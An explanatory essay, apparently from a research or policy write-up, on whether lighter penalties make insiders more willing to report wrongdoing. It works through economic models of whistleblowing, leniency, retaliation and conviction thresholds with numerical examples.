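# Do lighter penalties make insiders more willing to report wrongdoing?

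## What does it mean to ask whether lighter penalties bring more reports?

People inside an organisation often learn of wrongdoing before any regulator, journalist or customer does. Whether they tell anyone depends on how sure they are, how serious it seems and what they expect their employer to do to them. It may also depend on what they think will happen to the wrongdoer, which is why lighter penalties might bring more reports. An engineer who would speak up if the likely result were a modest fine and a repaired machine may keep quiet if the report could close the plant or send a friend to prison.

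Lighter penalties could instead discourage reports, because few people will take the risk of reporting if the wrongdoer receives only a token fine. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing), makes a similar argument in *Why Whistleblowing Works* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argues that penalties must be substantial because no rational person would risk a job, a career and personal safety if nothing will come of it.

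Both arguments may be sound, but about different people and different penalties.

### Insiders, reports and why enforcement needs them

An insider is an employee, former employee or contractor who knows of wrongdoing through their work. Most existing legal protections for people who report wrongdoing cover employees. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, a central question is whether protections at AI companies should extend to contractors.

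Reporting means telling someone who can act on the wrongdoing. An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance office or a company hotline; an external report goes to a regulator, the police or another outside body. OpenAI, for example, has a "Raising Concerns Policy" that sets out how its employees can raise issues. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites this policy to show that AI companies can describe such arrangements in public. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), a law protecting people who report breaches of EU rules, member states must encourage internal reports where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. Insiders may still go straight to the authorities. According to eucrim, a European criminal-law journal, the law protects people who go public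 only if certain conditions are met, for instance if earlier reports to the authorities led to no proper action.

Many insiders report internally first and go outside later. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the first reports were internal, while at least 83% of the last ones were external. The sample contains only well-known cases in which the report succeeded, so it is a poor guide to insiders who gave up after the first attempt. The channel matters here because it changes the penalty that may follow, since a complaint to a manager may cost a colleague a bonus, while one to a regulator may cost the company millions.

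Governments rely on insiders to report wrongdoing because outsiders see so little of it. EU legislators opened their case for the law with this reason, writing that people at work are "often the first to know" about threats to the public interest. Some of the best figures come from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), for which members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, described 2,402 frauds they had investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit, the next most common method, and 1% for confessions. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

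Those figures cover only occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The organisation is the victim, so it has good reason to welcome a report. When the organisation profits from the wrongdoing, its auditors may be less eager to find it, and detection probably depends more on individual insiders. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the point to AI, where companies largely regulate themselves and outsiders have trouble seeing how systems work.

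### Whose penalty?

Talk of "the penalty" for a wrong usually runs together several penalties, and insiders have different reasons to care about each.

A corporate sanction, such as a fine or an order to stop some activity, falls on the organisation. An insider who did nothing wrong may still be harmed if shares lose value, a project closes or colleagues lose their jobs. A lighter sanction gives insiders who worry about these losses less reason to stay silent, but it also makes reporting less worthwhile for those who want the organisation to face consequences.

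An individual sanction, such as dismissal, a personal fine or prison, falls on the person who committed the wrong. The insider's report therefore affects a particular person, often a close coworker. ACFE found that employers dismissed 68% of perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. An employee who reports a colleague's fraud can therefore expect the colleague to at least lose their job.

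Some insiders took part in the wrongdoing themselves. A bookkeeper who entered false figures on orders from above may be punished for it if she reports. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied were complicit to some degree. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and pays insiders for useful information, cut four awards in one year because the recipient had joined in the misconduct or profited from it, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Leniency is a reduced penalty promised in return for disclosure, and self-reporting is disclosure by the person or organisation that committed the wrong. Much of the economic theory deals with people who took part, so its results do not automatically apply to bystanders, who have no penalty to escape.

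The last kind of penalty falls on people who retaliate against someone for reporting, whether by shutting them out, dismissing them or suing them. Retaliation is common, affecting 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample. The European Union requires its member states to penalise people who retaliate. Nobody would expect a lighter penalty here to bring more reports, since it would deter retaliation less and make reporting more dangerous. So the claim that lighter penalties help can only concern the penalties for the original wrong. Those penalties can still affect retaliation, because a manager who faces ruin if the wrong comes out has more reason to silence the person who knows.

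### Severity, certainty and seriousness

Sanction severity is the size of the penalty if someone proves the wrongdoing. Certainty is the chance that someone proves it and the penalty follows. An insider who says "nothing will be done" is mostly doubting certainty. Kohn's argument covers both, since he wants an agency that will investigate properly and large penalties. A government could meet the first demand by hiring better investigators, without changing any fines.

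The seriousness of the wrong is a separate matter from the severity of the penalty. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it when they had convincing evidence and when the wrong was serious. They may care more about stopping a dangerous practice than a petty one, so this finding is not evidence that people report more when punishment is heavy.

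In ordinary records, it is hard to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wrong's seriousness, because states punish serious wrongs more heavily and also pursue them harder. If heavily punished wrongs attract more reports, their seriousness might explain the whole pattern. A clean test has to change only the penalty for the same wrong.

### Becker's formula and what insiders do to it

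The standard theory of penalties comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment, allowing for the chance of escaping it. In the simplest case, where the offender neither likes nor dislikes risk, what counts is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection and conviction × size of the penalty

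Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine both carry an expected penalty of $100, but the second needs far fewer police officers, judges and juries. A fine costs society little because the money only changes hands, whereas catching people is expensive. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to let the chance of conviction fall towards zero and raise the penalty until the product of the two deters the right number of offences.

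Economists, including Becker, saw limits to relying on a tiny chance of a huge penalty. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes this limit in its model. Stigler pointed out that very heavy penalties for small wrongs remove the reason to stop at small ones. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Becker also considered the view, common among judges, that offenders respond more to certainty than to severity. In his model, this is true of people who enjoy risk, and for them a tiny chance of a huge penalty is not the best policy.

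One of Becker's qualifications is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. The size of the penalty then affects the chance of imposing it, because people decide whether to convict.

Polinsky and Shavell list the size of the sanction and the probability of detection as separate choices for the state, with the probability depending on how much public money goes into finding violators. That is reasonable for speeding, where the state can buy more patrol cars, but much less so for wrongdoing that comes to light only if an employee reports it. If the employee's decision depends on the size of the penalty, the state can't set the two separately, because changing the penalty also raises or lowers the chance of detection.

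Suppose the fine is $1,000, the chance of detection is 10%, and every detection starts with an insider's report. The expected penalty, which is the fine times the chance of detection, is $100. The government then halves the fine to $500. If insiders ignore the change, the expected penalty drops to $50. If they decide that a $500 fine is too small to be worth reporting for, and the chance of detection falls to 5%, it drops to $25. If the cut persuades more of them to report and the chance rises to 15%, it is $75. In that last case reports go up by half, but would-be wrongdoers still have less to fear. The chance would have to rise above 20% for the lighter fine to deter more. More generally, cutting a penalty by some factor strengthens deterrence (the effect of an expected penalty in preventing wrongdoing) only if it raises the chance of detection by a larger factor.

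Lighter penalties can therefore bring more reports without reducing wrongdoing, as in the 15% example. Whether they make insiders more or less willing to report, and by how much, depends on why insiders report. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, found that the best penalty varies with the assumed motives and is not, in general, the largest possible one.

Whether lighter penalties make insiders more willing to report depends on the share of insiders aware of wrongdoing who report it. The total number of reports is a poor measure because it can rise without any change in willingness if lighter fines lead to more wrongdoing. A few people can also distort the total. Of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 came from two people. The insiders who matter most here are marginal ones, who are close enough to indifferent that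 a policy change could alter their decision. Lighter penalties won't affect those who would report, or stay silent, regardless.

### Three ways to lighten a penalty

As in the example above, a government can cut the penalty for everyone who commits a given wrong, whether or not anyone reported it. Bystanders who think the current penalty is too harsh may then become more willing to report, but wrongdoers whom nobody reports also have less to fear.

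Leniency is narrower than lighter penalties across the board, because the authorities promise a reduction in advance only to those who disclose, and everyone else pays in full. Take an offender who faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. Silence costs $100 on average, while coming forward for half the fine costs $500 for certain. The offer is worth taking only if the reduction exceeds 90% or the chance of getting caught rises above one half. Full immunity would save the offender $100 on average, or $1,000 if the fine for the silent were $10,000. Leniency thus works better when the ordinary penalty is heavy, and evidence that it brings people forward is no evidence that lighter penalties across the board would do the same. *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers* points out that the early debate on the best fines for cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices, could not take leniency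 programmes into account because they came later.

The remaining policy is to decide on a lower penalty only after established harm, meaning harm that has already happened and been traced to its source. A regulator might then settle for a smaller fine, or for repairs instead of a shutdown. Insiders who kept silent before the harm were considering the penalty they expected then, so a later reduction that nobody foresaw cannot change what they did. It can still influence people who are deciding whether to report. Even when the harm is public, insiders may be the only ones who know who was warned, or whether another product has the same fault. The wrongdoing also may not have stopped. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases, it was ongoing rather than a single event.

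If regulators regularly reduce penalties in this way, insiders will come to expect it and some may report sooner. Would-be wrongdoers will also count on the smaller penalty from the start.

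## By what routes can a penalty change an insider's decision to report?

A smaller penalty can change an insider's decision only if the penalty matters to them, and it may matter in several ways at once. An employee can want her company fined and still worry about what the fine will do to her own department. The formula below combines such considerations, and the insider reports if the result is above zero. Economists have modelled most of these considerations separately, but no single source combines them in this form.

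gain from reporting = q(aH + vS + bS − kS − oS) − r(S)L + m

| Part | Meaning | Effect of a lighter S |
|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the report leads to a penalty | may raise it |
| aH | value the insider places on stopping the harm | none directly |
| vS | wish to see the wrong punished | less reason to report |
| bS | reward, as a share of the penalty | less reason to report |
| kS | cost of the penalty that reaches the insider and colleagues | more reason to report |
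| oS | the insider's own liability | usually more reason to report |
| r(S)L | chance of retaliation times the loss it would cause | more reason to report, if r rises with S |
| m | relief of conscience | none |

S is the severity of the sanction, and v, b, k and o are weights. All amounts are in the same made-up points, so that a wish for justice can be compared with a lost job. If k is 0.3, a penalty of 100 feels to the insider like a loss of 30. S can stand for a corporate sanction or an individual one, but the weights will differ. A fine on a huge company may do the insider almost no harm, while a prison sentence for a friend could weigh more than anything else in the formula.

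q multiplies the amounts in brackets because they count only if the report leads to a penalty. For aH this is a simplification, since a manager may fix a fault without punishing anyone. Retaliation and relief of conscience stand outside the brackets because both can follow a report that achieves nothing. In *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, Ercole's (2026) game-theory model of Britain's National Health Service, managers instead retaliate only if they reject the report, so a better chance of success would also make reporting safer. That may be too optimistic, because everyone in Beri and Baker's sample eventually succeeded and most still suffered retaliation, though some of it probably came before the success.

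### What insiders hope to achieve

The value of stopping the harm, aH, does not include S. An insider who wants a contaminated medicine off the shelves gets what she wants whether the manufacturer pays one million dollars or ten. In Arce's *Corporate Virtue*, a model of how workplace cultures treat people who report, an insider who wants to protect the public counts silence as a loss equal to the wrongdoer's gain multiplied by the number of people affected, whatever the penalty. But some penalties stop the harm themselves, such as an order to close a production line. Replacing that order with a fine may leave the line running, and then H shrinks along with S. H also covers only harm that a report can still prevent, so it may be close to zero once the damage is complete.

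Relief of conscience, m, doesn't depend on the penalty either, since it comes from speaking up. The fixed burdens of reporting, such as time and stress, can be included in m as negative amounts.

A lighter penalty does weaken the wish to see the wrong punished, vS. In the formula this wish grows steadily with S, which is probably wrong for very heavy penalties. Someone who thinks a colleague deserves to lose a bonus may be appalled at the thought of prison, and v then turns negative. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) traces this idea to a 1937 law review article by Michael and Wechsler, who argued that jurors or witnesses may refuse to take part when the punishment seems unfairly high, and an insider is a kind of witness.

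The available evidence doesn't clearly show which of these motives dominates. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87% of their 30 cases, but "moral" could mean a wish to stop harm, a wish for justice or a need to live with oneself. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, which correspond roughly to m, v and a. Only the wish for justice would fade if penalties became lighter. At least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers also had a grudge, which may work like v, although some people with grudges would be satisfied with seeing their boss embarrassed.

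Where the law entitles insiders to a percentage of the penalty, the reward, bS, shrinks in proportion to the penalty. The SEC, for example, pays between 10% and 30%. Most insiders have no such offer, so for them b is zero.

### What the penalty costs the insider

A lighter penalty reduces kS, the losses that a penalty spreads to the insider and colleagues. Beri and Baker recorded worry about the effect on the organisation as having held the whistleblower back in only two of the 30 cases. This is weak evidence that k is small, because insiders with a large k are the most likely to have kept quiet, and newspapers did not write about them.

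A lighter penalty also reduces the insider's own liability, so a bookkeeper who helped to falsify the accounts faces less punishment for coming forward. But insiders can also be punished for staying silent. Arce considers insiders who report to avoid guilt by association, because they expect the same penalty as the wrongdoer if someone finds out that they knew and did nothing. A heavier penalty gives them more reason to report.

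The weight o must therefore be the liability that reporting brings minus the liability it avoids. It is positive for a bookkeeper who would otherwise never be caught. It is negative for a safety officer who did nothing wrong but whom the law would punish for keeping quiet, so cutting the penalty makes her less likely to report.

The formula represents retaliation as its probability, r(S), times the loss it would cause, L. Fear of retaliation held back at least 43% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. The records were often unclear, so the share may be as high as 83%. The formula assumes that r rises with the penalty S because a manager with more to lose will fight harder. If r is instead the same for small and large penalties, retaliation still deters insiders, but cutting the penalty doesn't reduce that deterrent.

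### When does a lighter penalty raise reporting?

Suppose that the penalty goes up by one point and q stays the same. The total in brackets changes by v + b − k − o, which the insider experiences only with probability q. Expected retaliation rises by r′L, where r′ is the increase in the chance of retaliation for each extra point of penalty. A heavier penalty lowers the gain from reporting, and a lighter one raises it, if

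q(v + b − k − o) < r′L

or, after dividing by q and rearranging,

k + o + r′L/q > v + b

The left side contains the ways a bigger penalty hurts the insider, and the right side contains the ways it pleases or pays them. The condition gives only the direction in which a change in the penalty pushes the insider, so it omits aH and m, which affect how close the insider is to reporting.

Retaliation weighs more heavily when the chance of success, q, is low. If r′L is 0.1 and q is 0.5, retaliation adds 0.2 to the left-hand side. If q is only 0.1, it adds 1, which would outweigh even a strong wish for punishment. So lighter penalties affect hopeful and sceptical insiders differently. For an insider who thinks the report will probably go nowhere, a heavier penalty mostly means a more dangerous manager. A lighter penalty may still leave such insiders far from reporting, because a low q also reduces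 everything they could hope to achieve. Beri and Baker found that doubt about whether anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of cases.

### Two insiders and one cut

The same penalty cut can make one insider more willing to report and another less willing, as two hypothetical insiders show. Both believe that a report has an even chance of leading to a penalty (q = 0.5), and both would lose 50 points if they faced retaliation (L = 50). The chance of retaliation is r(S) = 0.2 + 0.002S, or 40% for a penalty of 100 and 28% for a penalty of 40. Neither insider took part in the wrongdoing and no reward is offered, so b and o are zero.

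The loyal insider wants the harm to stop (aH = 40), cares little about punishment (v = 0.1), feels the company's losses strongly (k = 0.3) and would feel some relief at having spoken (m = 5). The other insider doesn't care about the harm (aH = 0), wants the wrongdoer punished (v = 0.5), hardly feels the company's losses (k = 0.05) and would feel no relief at having spoken (m = 0).

| Insider | Penalty | Expected result of the report | Expected retaliation | Conscience | Gain | Decision |
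|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 100 | 0.5 × (40 + 10 − 30) = 10 | −20 | +5 | −5 | silent |
| Loyal | 40 | 0.5 × (40 + 4 − 12) = 16 | −14 | +5 | +7 | reports |
| Wants punishment | 100 | 0.5 × (50 − 5) = 22.5 | −20 | 0 | +2.5 | reports |
| Wants punishment | 40 | 0.5 × (20 − 2) = 9 | −14 | 0 | −5 | silent |

Cutting the penalty from 100 to 40 gains a report from the loyal insider and loses one from the insider who wants punishment. The condition gives the same answer as the table. Here r′L/q is 0.2, so a lighter penalty encourages anyone whose v − k is below 0.2 to report. The value of v − k is −0.2 for the loyal insider and 0.45 for the insider who wants punishment.

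The size of the cut also matters. The loyal insider gains 15 − 0.2S from reporting, so she reports if the penalty S is below 75. The other insider gains 0.125S − 10, so he reports if it is above 80. Between 75 and 80, neither reports. A government that cut the penalty from 100 to 78 would lose his report without gaining hers. It might conclude that lighter penalties reduce reporting, even though she would have reported if it had cut the penalty below 75.

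The change in total reports depends on the mix of insiders. With three loyal insiders for every one who wants punishment, the cut to 40 triples the number of reports, and with the proportions reversed it reduces them by two thirds. Who reports could change even if the total doesn't, which may affect what the authorities hear about.

### How the penalty can change the chance of proof

So far q has stayed fixed. Becker had already noted that judges and juries may balk at heavy punishments, and Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, built a model on the idea. If courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, he argues, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. *Criminal procedure*, a lecture handout from the Prague University of Economics and Business, goes through the steps. A judge can make two mistakes, convicting an innocent person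 or acquitting a guilty one, and convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least

loss from convicting the innocent ÷ (loss from convicting the innocent + loss from acquitting the guilty)

If a judge thinks a wrongful conviction is three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, they will convict only if they are at least 75% sure of guilt. A heavier penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse but doesn't change how bad a wrongful acquittal is. If the ratio rises from three to nine, the judge wants to be 90% sure, and some cases that would have succeeded now fail. The same documents and testimony from an insider are therefore more likely to lead to a conviction if the penalty is lighter.

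The best field evidence comes from criminal trials. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) studies cases at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. In that period England abolished the death penalty for one type of offence after another, and the American Revolution abruptly stopped the shipping of convicts to the colonies. Juries convicted more often after both changes, and the increases lasted. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), the chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points after the death penalty ended and by about 5 points after the shipping of convicts stopped.

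Few insiders' reports could lead to an execution, though, and the Prague handout notes that the effect should be weaker for fines than for prison. The laboratory evidence on fines is mixed. Feess and colleagues ran an experiment with 144 people in Bonn, half of whom could pocket money meant for a children's charity. The other half acted as judges and saw only whether the money was gone. In some rounds, the money had a 50% chance of disappearing by accident. In those rounds, 58% of judges who made a single decision imposed a fine of 1,200 points, but only 31% imposed one of 3,600.

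But most of that drop seems to have come from deterrence. Fewer people took the money when the fine was high, so a missing donation was more likely to be an accident. The chance that it meant theft was almost 90% with the low fine and about 60% with the high one. To separate the two effects, the researchers asked another group of judges whether they would punish for each possible number of thieves. If nine of the twelve potential thieves had taken the money, 79% of these judges would have punished at the low fine and 76% at the high one. That gap of less than four points is the part that fits Andreoni's reasoning. When accidents were impossible, so guilt was certain, 86% punished at the low fine and 83% at the high one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

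Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found that doubling the penalty did not change people's decisions to punish. In their experiment, 504 people took part in groups of three. One person could take points from another, and a third decided whether to punish after seeing a coloured ball that hinted at the truth. The third person punished in 65% of cases when the ball pointed to guilt and 18% when it pointed to innocence. One possible reason this result differs from Feess's is that each punisher faced only one size of penalty, whereas Feess's judges faced both and may have paid more attention to the contrast.

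Together, these results suggest that lighter fines would raise q only a little, and mostly for insiders who have suspicions but no proof. If an insider can hand over emails that prove guilt, the size of the fine should hardly affect the verdict.

Managers, as well as judges, can cause a report to fail. In Ercole's model, managers consider how many colleagues back the insider up, and colleagues who do so expose their own conduct to investigation. They support a report only if the wrong is serious enough, and the more they stand to lose by incriminating themselves, the more serious it has to be. Protecting the insider's job can therefore bring more reports without leading managers to accept more of them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members. Lighter penalties for the colleagues' own part in the wrong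 should help in the same way, though Ercole's case for this is purely theoretical. The model also penalises managers who reject a report that later turns out to be true. Making that penalty heavier raises q, but only if the truth is likely to come out.

A higher q encourages an insider to report only if his total in brackets is positive. An insider who dreads the penalty more than he values stopping the harm has another reason to keep quiet when conviction is more likely. The insider who wants punishment has a positive total, so a large enough rise in q could keep him reporting after the cut from 100 to 40. His gain from reporting would then be 18q − 14, which is positive only if q exceeds 0.78. A rise of 22 percentage points, as large as the one at the Old Bailey, would take q from 0.5 to 0.72, and he would still not report.

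## What is the best penalty when reports depend on people's motives?

A lighter penalty may persuade one insider to report but discourage another, so a regulator that relies on insiders has to guess why they report before it can choose a penalty. Heyes and Kapur model this problem with a regulator that decides how severely to punish wrongdoers whom employees expose and how often to pursue the employees' tips. The employees get no reward. Psychologists and sociologists disagree about what motivates whistleblowers, so Heyes and Kapur turn three rival theories into rules of thumb that an employee might follow. The employee may want to do what is best for society, impose costs on the employer, or have a clear conscience.

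The best policy varies with the rule, but it generally sets the penalty below the maximum and leaves some tips unpursued, even if pursuing them would cost the regulator nothing.

### Three motives, three fines

A regulator could have good reason to ignore a tip, even a free one, as an example with made-up numbers shows. The example is much cruder than Heyes and Kapur's model. The penalty is a fine on a firm, and the insider is an employee who knows of the violation but took no part in it. The harm an employee suffers from reporting ranges evenly from 0 to 100 points across employees, so a benefit of 50 points persuades half of them to report. For now, the regulator pursues every tip, and every pursued tip leads to the fine.

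Public-spirited employees value stopping the harm at 100 points, but they count a fifth of the fine as a loss to society because it closes workshops and eliminates jobs. Employees who want to hurt the firm gain a fifth of the fine from reporting. Those who want a clear conscience gain 50 points from reporting, whatever the outcome. Each cell below gives the share of employees who report, followed by the firm's expected penalty.

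| Fine | Public-spirited | Wants to impose costs | Wants a clear conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80%, 80 | 20%, 20 | 50%, 50 |
| 250 | 50%, 125 | 50%, 125 | 50%, 125 |
| 400 | 20%, 80 | 80%, 320 | 50%, 200 |

When employees are public-spirited, cutting the fine from 400 to 250 brings more reports and raises the firm's expected penalty. Cutting it again to 100 brings still more reports but lowers the expected penalty. A fine of 250 therefore deters most, and a regulator would not choose a larger one even if the law allowed it. When employees want to impose costs, a larger fine also makes them more likely to report, so doubling it quadruples the expected penalty. When employees want a clear conscience, the fine doesn't affect whether they report, so the chance of detection stays the same when the penalty changes, as in Becker's model.

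At a fine of 250, the three groups behave identically, so a regulator that has only charged 250 could not tell from its records which kind of employee it had. It could find out only by changing the fine.

The argument for ignoring some tips is that penalties can deter too much. A firm that faces an enormous expected penalty may spend more on precautions than the harm would have cost, or drop a useful product altogether. Suppose the regulator wants an expected penalty of 100. It needs a fine of about 138 if employees are public-spirited, 224 if they want to impose costs and 200 if they want a clear conscience. Now suppose the law fixes the fine at 400. The regulator could reduce the expected penalty to 100 by pursuing about 56% of tips from employees who want to impose costs, or half of tips from employees who want a clear conscience. With public-spirited employees, the expected penalty would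 be only 80 if the regulator pursued every tip, and lower if it ignored any, so it could reach 100 only with a smaller fine.

This is a fairly weak argument for ignoring tips, because a regulator that can choose the fine would do better to lower it and stop the harm in every case. The argument is also weak for offences such as fraud, which nobody wants firms to commit at all.

Mistaken tips provide a better argument for lighter penalties. *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the law and the research by Bigus and Momsen (2023), cites a study by Kuang, Lee and Qin of 770 external reports about financial misconduct at listed US companies between 2004 and 2014. Investigators substantiated only 237 of them. Some of the others may have been true, but a regulator that acts on every tip will sometimes punish a firm that did nothing wrong, which makes obeying the law less of a protection. If the regulator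 fines half of all violators 250 points, and a tenth of law-abiding firms the same amount, obeying saves a firm an average of only 100 points, rather than the 125 it would save if no law-abiding firms were fined. Employees with a grudge may supply many of the mistaken tips. If a heavier fine attracts more such tips, a lighter fine or a more selective regulator could deter better, even if pursuing tips costs nothing.

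### Colleagues who watch one another

In Arce's model, the penalty falls on an individual, and the potential reporter is a colleague who has no authority over the wrongdoer and took no part in the wrongdoing. Members of a large organisation meet in random pairs. In each pair, one person does a piece of work and can either follow or break an ethical rule, while the other chooses whether to monitor them. Anyone who monitors and sees a violation reports it.

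| | Worker violates | Worker obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor watches | monitor H − m, worker −P | monitor −R − m, worker −F |
| Monitor doesn't watch | monitor −x, worker e | both 0 |

The worker gains e from an unnoticed violation, pays the penalty P for a reported one and loses F if someone accuses them falsely. P is larger than F. Watching costs the monitor m. H is the "hero's" payoff for exposing a real wrong, R is what a monitor suffers as a "rat" for checking up on an honest colleague, and x is what an unreported violation costs the monitor. (H and m are not the harm and the relief of conscience in the earlier formula.)

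The only equilibrium in this organisation is a mixed one, with some people doing one thing and some the other, in proportions where nobody would gain by switching. If everyone watched, nobody would violate, and watching would be wasted effort. If nobody watched, everyone would violate, and watching would become worthwhile.

Call the share who watch λ. A worker who violates gets (1 − λ)e − λP on average, and one who obeys gets −λF. The two are equal when

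λ = e/(P + e − F)

When e = 1 and F = 0, half of all monitors watch if P is 1, but only a fifth do if P is 4. The share falls because a one-in-five chance of losing 4 is enough to offset a four-in-five chance of gaining 1.

The same reasoning from the monitor's side gives the share of workers who violate, (R + m)/(H + R + x). With R = 1, m = 1, H = 3 and x = 4, the share is 25%. The penalty P isn't in the formula, so the share is the same whether P is 1 or 4.

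Economists who study inspections know this counterintuitive result well. Each side's share has to keep the other side indifferent between its two options, so it depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the employer raises P from 1 to 4 while half of all monitors are still watching. Violating now loses 1.5 points on average, so violations drop. Monitors then find little to report, and some stop watching. Once only a fifth are still watching, violating breaks even again and the violation rate climbs back to 25%, so the heavier penalty ends up reducing monitoring but not violations.

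If the example is reversed and P is cut from 4 to 1, the share who watch and report rises from 20% to 50%, because violations surge for a while and watching becomes worthwhile. The lighter penalty doesn't make anyone less reluctant to report, since the penalty isn't part of the monitor's payoffs and nobody in the model keeps quiet to spare a colleague. λ measures how many people watch, whereas willingness to report concerns people who already know of a violation, and in this model all of them report. An unexpected reduction after harm is established would not set off this rise in violations and watching.

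The surge is also a doubtful description of real workplaces. Bigus and Momsen describe research by Kaptein in which employees who saw more unethical behaviour were less willing to report it internally and more willing to report it externally. Arce's monitors all become more willing to report as violations spread, which matches only the finding on external reporting.

Treating reporters better by raising H from 3 to 7 cuts violations from 25% to about 17%. Unexpectedly, it adds no watchers in the long run, because H affects only the monitor's payoffs.

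The penalty has no effect on the violation rate only if it has no effect on x. When monitors fear guilt by association, x equals P, the violator's own punishment. With the other numbers unchanged, 25% of workers violate when the penalty is 4 and 40% when it is 1. In this case, a lighter penalty increases both monitoring and violations.

### Heroes, rats and the proportionate penalty

Most employees are watchers on some occasions and watched on others. Arce therefore gives each person an even chance of landing in either role and a plan for both, such as watching when they are the monitor and violating when they are the worker. Plans that do well spread, as people learn from what happens to their colleagues. He then looks for a mix of plans that no alternative can grow within, a property called neutral stability. The mix has it if

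H + R + x = P + e − F

The left side is how much more watching is worth when the colleague is violating than when they are obeying. The right side is how much more violating is worth when nobody is watching. In the example above, the left side is 8, so with e = 1 and F = 0 the penalty has to be 7, and one monitor in eight watches.

If the two sides must match, a heavier penalty goes with fewer violations, because some term on the left must rise with it. For example, if P rises from 7 to 15 and H rises by 8 to match, violations fall from 25% to 12.5%. Arce presents this as a way to restore Becker's link between punishment and deterrence, which does not hold in the basic game. The share of violations that someone reports still falls, from 12.5% to 6.25%.

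He also uses the condition as a guide to proportionate punishment, which depends on why people report and how their colleagues treat them. In a "rat" culture, someone who exposes a real wrong fares as badly as someone who pries into an honest colleague's work, so H = −R. In a culture without retaliation, R = 0, which he takes to be the aim of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. In an organisation that worries about false accusations, the hero's payoff falls by R + F, the damage such accusations do. Reporters may want to avoid sharing the blame (x = P), or to protect the n people whom the violation would harm by e each (x = ne).

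| Culture | Penalty if reporters fear sharing the blame | Penalty if reporters want to protect others |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | anything above e, provided F = e | (n − 1)e + F |
| No retaliation | left open, provided H = e − F | (n − 1)e + F + H |
| Worried about false accusations | e | ne |

The bottom row gives an eye-for-an-eye penalty, equal to the violator's gain or the total harm, depending on the motive. The other penalties in the right-hand column are close to the total harm. For example, if ten people each lose 1 point and a false accusation carries a loss of 0.5, the penalty is 9.5 in a rat culture and 10 in a culture without retaliation where the hero's payoff is 0.5.

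Arce argues that rat cultures need disproportionately heavy punishment, because fewer people monitor when reporting brings them trouble. His formulas support this for reporters who fear sharing the blame, but slightly contradict it for those who want to protect others. In the example, the rat culture has the lighter penalty and slightly more monitors, at 10% against 9.5%. Its disadvantage is a higher violation rate. If R and m are both 0.5, 10% of its workers violate, compared with about 5% where nobody retaliates.

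The model has no mechanism that moves the penalty, P, towards any of these values. Employees copy each other's behaviour but don't set P, so the condition holds only if whoever sets it happens to choose the right number. The "proportionate" penalty is the one at which a certain mix of behaviour would last, not the one that brings the most reports or prevents the most harm.

### If motives shift, proof fails or colleagues meet again

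Both models take people's motives as given. Heyes and Kapur's main conclusion, that the right penalty varies with motives, holds even if motives change, but any particular fine is right only while they stay the same. A regulator that sets the fine at 138 because employees are public-spirited will have the wrong fine if the policy itself changes who the employees are or what they care about.

This could happen in at least two ways. In the experiment in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), setting up a reporting system seemed to weaken people's own motivation to follow the rules. Employers may also choose their staff with reporting in mind, as De Mot and Mungan suggest in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024). In their model, a firm that means to break the law hires a worker only if the profit the worker adds is at least the chance of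 a report times the penalty. With a 20% chance of a report, the firm would hire someone who adds 50 points of profit if the penalty is 200, because the expected cost is 40, but not if the penalty is 300, because the expected cost is 60.

The firm in this model can't tell which applicants would report, so it rejects the less productive ones. A firm that could guess would presumably reject the conscientious ones, and heavy penalties would then gradually leave it with few employees who would report wrongdoing. De Mot and Mungan acknowledge that direct evidence of such hiring is hard to find, since managers have strong reason to hide it.

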